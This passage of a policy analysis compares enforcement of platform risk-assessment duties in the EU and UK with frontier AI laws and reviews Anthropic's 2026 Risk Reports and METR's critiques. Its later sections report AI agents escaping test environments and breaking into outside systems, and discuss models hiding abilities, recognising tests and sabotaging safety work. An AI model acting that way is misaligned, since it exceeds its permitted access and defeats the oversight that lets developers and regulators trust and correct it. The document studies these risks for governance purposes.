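Four weeks later, on 3 December, the Commission published preliminary findings about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Many use AI to make a public figure appear to recommend an investment, and link to a page that asks for the victim's payment details. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of these advertisements, viewed billions of times.

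Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission thinks Meta failed to learn from experience. It says Meta did not examine the scammers' repeated tactics well enough, did too little to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It suggests remedies that include checking who advertisers are and exchanging warnings with banks.

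If the Commission confirms these findings, recording a risk each year will not be enough to satisfy the EU duty. That would go further than the UK safe harbour, but it would also give companies a reason not to record risks, since Meta's candour about the risk has become part of the evidence against it. The Temu case weakens that incentive, because a company can also be fined for avoiding looking for a risk.

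Meta faces a similar accusation about its own data. *DSA tracker #10* (datalawgy, 2026) quotes preliminary findings from the summer that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use Instagram and Facebook at night. A regulator that can demand internal records is much better placed to make this kind of charge than the outside readers and cautious auditors who had examined the published assessments.

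### Ofcom's fines by ground

Ofcom began fining firms under the Online Safety Act in October 2025. The table sorts 13 penalties from the six months to March 2026. It excludes the daily penalties that Ofcom added to some of them.

| Provider | Age checks | Unanswered information requests | Risk assessment | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, October 2025 | | £20,000 | | |
| Itai Tech | £50,000 | £5,000 | | |
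| AVS | £1,000,000 | £50,000 | | |
| 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 | £50,000 | | |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | £30,000 | | |
| Im.ge | | £20,000 | | |
| 4chan, March 2026 | £450,000 | | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | £3,650,000 | £175,000 | £50,000 | £20,000 |

Five of the 13 penalties concerned age checks, and they accounted for about 94% of the total amount. Six concerned unanswered information requests. Only one concerned a risk assessment, and it accounted for just over 1% of the total amount.

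Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board known for anonymous and often extreme posts, for a copy of its illegal content risk assessment and fined it £20,000 when it did not respond. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan's lawyers say that it operates only in the United States, where the First Amendment protects it, and that it will not pay. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, have sued Ofcom in an American court.

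Other firms can learn almost nothing about how good an assessment must be from a fine for having none. The other cases were simpler still. According to Slaughter and May, AVS, which runs pornography sites, let visitors prove their age by uploading a photograph of an adult, so a child could easily use someone else's picture. Ofcom fined AVS in early December 2025, about four months after opening its investigation at the end of July. The Commission took almost five times as long to fine Temu.

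The comparison somewhat favours Ofcom, because AVS is much smaller than Temu and anyone can test an age check in an afternoon. But it fits the theory that precise rules take fewer resources to apply. The rule also had results, as 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks by the end of January 2026 and another 7 had blocked UK visitors.

Ofcom has started on harder cases. By March 2026 it had provisionally found that a suicide forum was breaching several duties, including the one to assess the risk of illegal content. It was also investigating whether the risk assessment by the provider of two image boards was suitable and sufficient. That month it told Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before releasing them. The investigations of X and of Instagram's Instants feature are the most likely to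 produce a British ruling on the quality of a large company's assessment.

Ofcom has also secured improvements without fines, as when Snapchat revised its risk assessment. This may well have helped Snapchat's users sooner, but other companies learned much less from it than they would have from a ruling.

### How definite the standard has become

The EU cases have moved at very different speeds:

| EU case | Proceedings opened | Latest result | Time taken |
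|---|---|---|---|
| Temu's assessment | 31 October 2024 | Fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| Temu's mitigations | 31 October 2024 | Preliminary findings, 17 November 2026 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta's scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | 31 months |
| TikTok's rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 32 months |
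| Grok on X | 26 January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 10 months so far |

A company writing an assessment today knows more about what the EU duty requires than Temu did in 2024. It must use evidence about its own service, test claims that are easy for it to test, and examine its recommender system, advertising and paid promotion. If it relies on moderators, it must assess whether it has enough. Any number it cites must measure what the mitigation is meant to change. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when announcing the Temu fine that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises", and the decisions show some of what that means in practice.

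Enforcement has begun to clarify what counts as evidence under the standard, but much less how much risk a company may leave in place. Both fines for bad assessments involved illegal products. Other laws already define an unsafe charger or a counterfeit shoe, so the Commission could show that the companies were wrong without setting its own threshold. No law defines how many sad videos a fifteen-year-old can safely watch in a row. The TikTok case will therefore be a much better test of how much risk the duty allows, but it is the slowest case in the table.

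In a final decision against TikTok, the Commission could fine the company for citing the wrong evidence and order it to measure how often its feed repeats a theme, without stating how often is too often. Smith's objection that the law is unpredictable would then still apply, but more narrowly. Tarn would know that it had to count the diet videos its feed showed each teenager, and it could compare the counts before and after a change to the ranking model, but it would still have to guess what count the Commission would accept.

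The delay also matters more for products that change quickly. Phone chargers in 2026 are much like those of 2024, so a decision about Temu's first assessment remains useful. TikTok changes its feed constantly, so any fine will probably concern a ranking system that the company has already replaced. X had added, exposed and restricted Grok's image editing before the Commission opened its case.

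## How frontier AI laws already use the method

Lawmakers started writing risk duties for frontier developers before any regulator had ruled on whether a platform's risk assessment was good enough. The European Union adopted its AI Act in May 2024. That August, California's legislature passed a bill with an explicit duty of reasonable care. The governor vetoed it, and California and New York have since enacted narrower laws.

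These laws share much of their vocabulary but impose two different kinds of duty. Some require a developer to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, while others require it only to publish and follow a plan for managing the risk.

Suppose a developer called Halden is about to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Halden's published plan promises to check customers' identities before giving them access to such a model. If Halden skips the checks and does nothing else about the risk, it would breach a duty to follow its plan as well as a duty to reduce the risk. If it had never promised any checks, the same conduct would breach only the duty to reduce the risk.

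### California's vetoed duty of care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Few if any models had reached those thresholds at the time.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" or materially help someone else cause it. Critical harm meant mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if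 an unreasonable risk remained.

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if it assessed the risk as too high. The UK Online Safety Act has no equivalent rule. A platform can rate a risk as high, adopt the measures in Ofcom's codes and keep operating.

The developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish redacted versions of its protocol and the audit report. The state attorney general could have sued over violations, but amendments in August 2024 limited the main fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $20 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing power.

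### The dispute over reasonable care

Earlier drafts of the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which critics read as a demand for something close to proof. The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", the phrase judges use in negligence cases.

Critics still thought the duty was too vague. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and its developer cannot predict what all of them will try. The problem is worse if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anybody can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If reasonable care meant preventing that, the duty might have amounted to a ban on releasing weights. The bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but it left the courts to decide what else a careful developer of an open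 model should do.

Supporters could reply that developers already owed this duty. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), American tort law requires everyone, including AI companies, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and called foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". American courts already disagree about when a gun manufacturer is liable for a shooting, and could disagree just as much about when an AI developer is liable for a hack.

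The critics were right that nobody could say exactly what the duty required, but that uncertainty existed before SB 1047. The bill reduced it a little by listing things a court should consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The companies covered could also afford lawyers, unlike the volunteers who run small forums in the UK.

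The bill would have added a public enforcer, which matters most for very large harms. A lawsuit cannot recover more than a company has. If Halden is worth $50 billion and its model helps cause $500 billion of damage, the threat of compensation reflects at most a tenth of the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues also pointed out that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that most viable claims settle before then, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. They concluded that tort law should supplement regulation but could not replace it.

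Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He objected that it could miss a dangerous small model while applying strict standards to harmless uses of a large one. The veto does not show whether a duty of reasonable care would have worked.

### The EU's duty to assess and mitigate

The EU AI Act also relies on size, but less rigidly. According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. All developers of such models have documentation and copyright duties. At 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds further duties.

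A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, which partly answers Newsom's objection that small models may also be dangerous.

Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the model's development, release and use. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

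The term "systemic risk" also appears in the Digital Services Act, but there it covers different things, such as the effects of a platform's feed on elections and teenagers' well-being. For AI models, the main examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, models that escape human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

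Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce these risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, addresses that question.

### The code, applied to Halden

A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework explaining how it will handle systemic risk. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how the steps might work for Halden's model.

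Halden first identifies the risks. The code requires every signatory to consider cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk the model might pose. This prevents the simplest evasion, which is to leave out an awkward risk.

It then analyses each risk by testing the model and considering how people might use it. METR's template has a tier for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

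Suppose Halden's model solves 44% of these challenges. Halden's testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, so the company adds a safety margin of ten percentage points, raising the result to 54%. It therefore treats the model as having reached the tier.

Next, Halden has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. METR's template sets two conditions for accepting the risk at this tier. Security must be strong enough to stop most criminals from stealing the weights, and customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities must prove who they are. If Halden has not met these conditions, it has to add mitigations and assess the model again before release.

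Neither the UK Act nor the Digital Services Act makes a company decide as explicitly as the code does whether its remaining risk is acceptable. A platform can record a "medium" residual risk without saying whether that is good enough. But Halden itself chose the 50% threshold, the eight-hour challenges and the ten-point margin. The code requires it to justify such choices but does not dictate them. METR states that its tiers are not prescribed by the code, and does not believe that its template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

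Finally, before putting the model on the market, Halden gives a model report describing the risks, tests and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also needs independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or Halden cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public gets less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

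Risk assessment starts long before release and continues afterwards. In METR's template, the developer runs lighter tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles. It also tests the model before giving it new tools or using it for major work inside the company. It repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable model, with some exceptions, and whenever the model or the assumptions behind the assessment change materially. These triggers are much more precise than the UK's "significant change", partly because developers can easily measure the computing power used in training.

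OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A developer that has not signed the code must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but gets no guarantee. Under the Act, only official European technical standards give a formal presumption of compliance, so the code offers a developer less protection than Ofcom's codes give a UK platform.

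### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Developers' duties under the EU Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Halden has a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not these duties.

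On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies before the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

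The Office soon had a harder case when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in summer 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar escape as an example of careless development, with a computer worm getting out of a company's test environment and damaging machines around the world. The Office questioned both companies after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

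Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and a model can escape from a test before then. But the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and require risk assessment throughout that life. This reading makes sense, since a model can hack somebody during testing as easily as after release. However, this is only guidance, and a court could disagree.

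Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). No platform regulator has such direct power over a product. So far, though, the AI Office is known to have used only its power to ask questions, and it has few staff to do more. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

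### SB 53 and the published framework

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. SB 53 followed the emphasis on transparency in a report that Newsom commissioned from AI and policy experts after the veto.

The law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply only to developers that, together with affiliated companies, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

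Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and who inside the company is responsible. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

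With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and describes the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These duties apply whether or not the company has released the model, so they cover some cases that are disputed in Europe.

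Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or physically injures someone. If nobody is hurt, a model's escape from a test would usually count only if it had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, developers should make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

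The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU's maximum fine for Halden is several hundred times as much.

SB 53 does not require Halden to make its model safe enough. Suppose Halden's framework promises identity checks for any model that scores at least 50% on the hacking test. If a model scores 55% and Halden releases it without those checks, Halden breaks the law. But Halden could legally release the same model without checks if it first raised the threshold to 70%, and published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The law does not let regulators reject the new threshold, even if they find the reasons unconvincing.

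SB 53 has a few protections against this. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Halden could not claim the model was harmless if its own tests showed otherwise. It also protects staff who report serious dangers. The publicity might deter the company too, although that depends on whether customers, investors or journalists read the new version.

### New York's RAISE Act

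New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended Act drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely, requiring a published framework and using the same $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

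New York kept a few stricter features. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The office's specialist staff may notice an evasive framework sooner than an attorney general who handles many kinds of lawsuits, but the office cannot order a developer to lower its risk threshold.

In both states, legislators passed a duty to prevent unreasonable risk, but the governor would not accept it, and the state ended up with a duty to publish instead.

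### Federal attempts to override the states

Some in Washington want to remove even these laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can override a state law.

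Other federal proposals would add duties. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting five days would cost Halden more than California's maximum penalty.

### Reducing the risk or keeping to the plan

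| Law | Main duty | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reduce the risk: take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The developer at first, and a court if the attorney general sued | A yearly independent auditor and the attorney general | Redacted safety protocol and audit report |
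| EU AI Act and its code | Reduce the risk: assess and mitigate it, and under the code release a model only if the risk is acceptable | The developer proposes and justifies it; the AI Office can object | The AI Office and, under the code, usually independent evaluators | Summaries, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Publish a plan and keep to it | The developer | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | The framework, and a report with each new model |
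| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a plan and keep to it | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general | The framework, and a report with each new model |

The UK and EU platform laws both require platforms to reduce risk, although the UK law does so less in practice because of its safe harbour.

A duty to follow a plan largely avoids the charge of vagueness. Halden wrote the plan, so it can hardly complain that it did not know what the plan required, and an official only has to compare the plan with what the company did. However, a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. A developer that promises identity checks at 50% takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising "appropriate safeguards". Companies therefore have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer over time. UK platforms have a similar incentive to overlook risks, since doing so can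 reduce their duties.

A duty to reduce risk covers dangers that the developer would prefer not to disclose, but someone must eventually decide how much risk is too much. The AI Office has not had to do this yet. Its position is more difficult than the Commission's was with Temu, because no existing law defines an acceptable chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid.

Courts may bring the two kinds of duty closer together. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If five developers promise identity checks for a model like Halden's in their published frameworks, a sixth that makes no such promise may comply with SB 53 and still look careless to a jury. Published frameworks could thus give the old duty of reasonable care some of the detail that SB 1047's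 critics found missing, but only after somebody has been hurt and has sued.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The platform rules now also apply directly to one frontier developer's main product. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web.

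OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must assess and mitigate the same systemic risks as the designated platforms, including effects on minors and elections. It must also pay for the annual audit, and if the auditor takes the full year, the public might not see the first assessment until spring 2028.

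Most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without web search. If a fourteen-year-old asks for a 500-calorie diet plan, the model may write one from what it learned in training. It is unclear whether OpenAI has to assess the risks of such answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI must include in its assessment. The Commission should insist on this reading, because an assessment of the search function alone would miss much of what worries parents.

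Even on the narrower reading, OpenAI has to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that, because the Digital Services Act covers risks to media pluralism, OpenAI should also examine the effect on news publishers, who lose readers when a chatbot summarises their articles. OpenAI also has to assess its advertising system, since it announced last summer that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Outside researchers will be able to request data to check OpenAI's work, an option the AI Act does not give them.

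OpenAI will therefore assess risk under two EU laws with different lists of risks. To limit the duplication, the AI Act's preamble says that a company that builds a model into a designated platform or search engine is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties if it follows the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Those risks probably include loss of control of a model and much of the danger from weapons. Manipulation is harder to place, because a chatbot that pushes voters towards one party could belong in either assessment.

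The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of turnover, twice the maximum under the AI Act. OpenAI could therefore face a larger fine for neglecting ChatGPT's effect on teenagers than for neglecting its ability to help with a cyberattack.

### Standalone chatbots in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share what it produces, but not one that only generates its own answers for a single user. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok app in the same way as X. The makers of two equally dangerous chatbots can have different duties because the chatbots are built differently.

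On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap, using a power that Parliament had granted earlier in the year. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes that providers should have to work out how likely their chatbots are to generate illegal material, and reduce that risk. They would face the same maximum fines as platforms. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

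Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how, not whether, to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

The change would stop chatbot providers from using one of the platforms' oldest defences, that users wrote the harmful posts, because the providers built the system that wrote the answers. But several of the relevant crimes depend on what a person intended, and a chatbot is not a person, so the regulations will have to set out how a provider should judge whether its chatbot's words are illegal.

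The proposal covers only illegal content. It would apply to a standalone chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill herself, but probably not to one that wrote her a starvation diet, even though social networks have to protect children from content that encourages eating disorders.

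## What the first frontier AI assessments show

Most of the early evidence about frontier developers' risk assessments comes from companies that chose to publish them and from outsiders those companies gave access to. Anthropic's assessments are the best documented, because METR has reviewed several and published its opinions. They raise the same questions as the platforms' assessments: whether the evidence supports the rating, whether the controls work, who is responsible, and whether the assessment ever changes a decision.

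### Anthropic's case for a low risk

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The second report, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic did not plan to release.

Much of the report concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's staff use its models to write code and do research, so a misaligned model could hide a weakness in the company's security or deliberately do poor work on safety. In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating to low in August.

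Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Anthropic also expects little harm from known misbehaviour, and considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Most of the remaining claims are about safeguards, such as monitoring what models do inside the company, and about whether Anthropic considered the right dangers.

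Anthropic offers four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect. They draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic judges that two of these arguments make such misalignment "unlikely", the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

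Combining the arguments is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a badly misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing each of two tests. If the results are independent, it has a 9% chance of passing both. But if it passes by recognising that it is being tested, it will probably pass both, and the second test adds almost no evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

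The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Campaigners objected when they heard that Meta planned to have AI write its risk assessments. Having Claude review this assessment is more awkward, because the question is whether Claude might be concealing something. Its approval should therefore count for very little, though it could still find a real gap in the argument.

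### METR's review of the misalignment rating

On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

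A "low" rating may be correct, but it is weak evidence of low risk if the developer's methods would usually produce it even when the risk is higher. Suppose the methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a higher risk should still think there is about a 17% chance after reading the report.

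METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell the public whether they made the monitoring look better or worse. Outside readers of platforms' reports can only guess this about redacted material.

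But METR saw little beyond that internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight", and they had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication.

Anthropic's feedback led METR to make minor changes in wording and some improvements to its methods, but METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had meanwhile changed the terms for future reviews. On 15 October it began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new terms. These terms address METR's limited access, but not the gaps METR found in the argument.

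METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now score too well on Anthropic's own best tests of research ability for the tests to show how capable they are.

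Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes objections without changing its conclusions. That is a fair description of much of the August report, although Anthropic did raise the misalignment rating.

### Whether the controls were working

Ofcom found that platforms described their controls at length without showing how well they worked. The August report disclosed a more basic failure at Anthropic, which uses programs called classifiers that are meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations that contractors had with the models.

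When Anthropic published its first Risk Report, it therefore didn't know that one of its main safeguards had a gap. ai.rud.is notes that the company later revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low". The extra danger may have been small, since a contractor is probably less likely to be building a weapon than an anonymous member of the public. But Anthropic would have found the gap if it had simply counted which conversations had passed through the filter.

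Anthropic also learned late about some of its models' misbehaviour. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but had missed a set of transcripts. It came across that set in August, while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

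The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, before anyone had noticed it, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, but it found several of the report's supporting claims weak. The January break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not directly contradict METR. But it shows that a company can have an incident without knowing, and Ofcom criticised platforms for treating a lack of detected harm as proof of low risk.

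Anthropic did better at assigning responsibility than most of the UK firms, two-thirds of which named nobody. Its framework has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. The filters still failed to cover contractors for eleven months, which suggests that a named officer is of little use unless someone regularly tells them whether the safeguards are running.

### The ratings for automated research

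Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond what people can manage. In the February report, it rated the risk of this causing a catastrophe as very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but said the report did not adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the overall argument had a larger gap, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work itself. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to revise the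 public report in response.

By the autumn, there was evidence of partial acceleration. METR published two documents on 5 November after a study with much broader access to Anthropic's internal data. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed.

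METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic set its own threshold for automated research, revised it after the February report and judged whether its models had crossed it. SB 53 permits this if the company publishes the changes and its reasons.

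METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in each of its four reviews of 2026:

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May | Automated research, February report | Very low | The evidence in the report did not establish the rating |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Low | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
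| November | Automated research, August report | Low | The models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR often relied on its own reasons for agreeing with Anthropic, so its agreement is better evidence about the models than about the quality of Anthropic's assessments.

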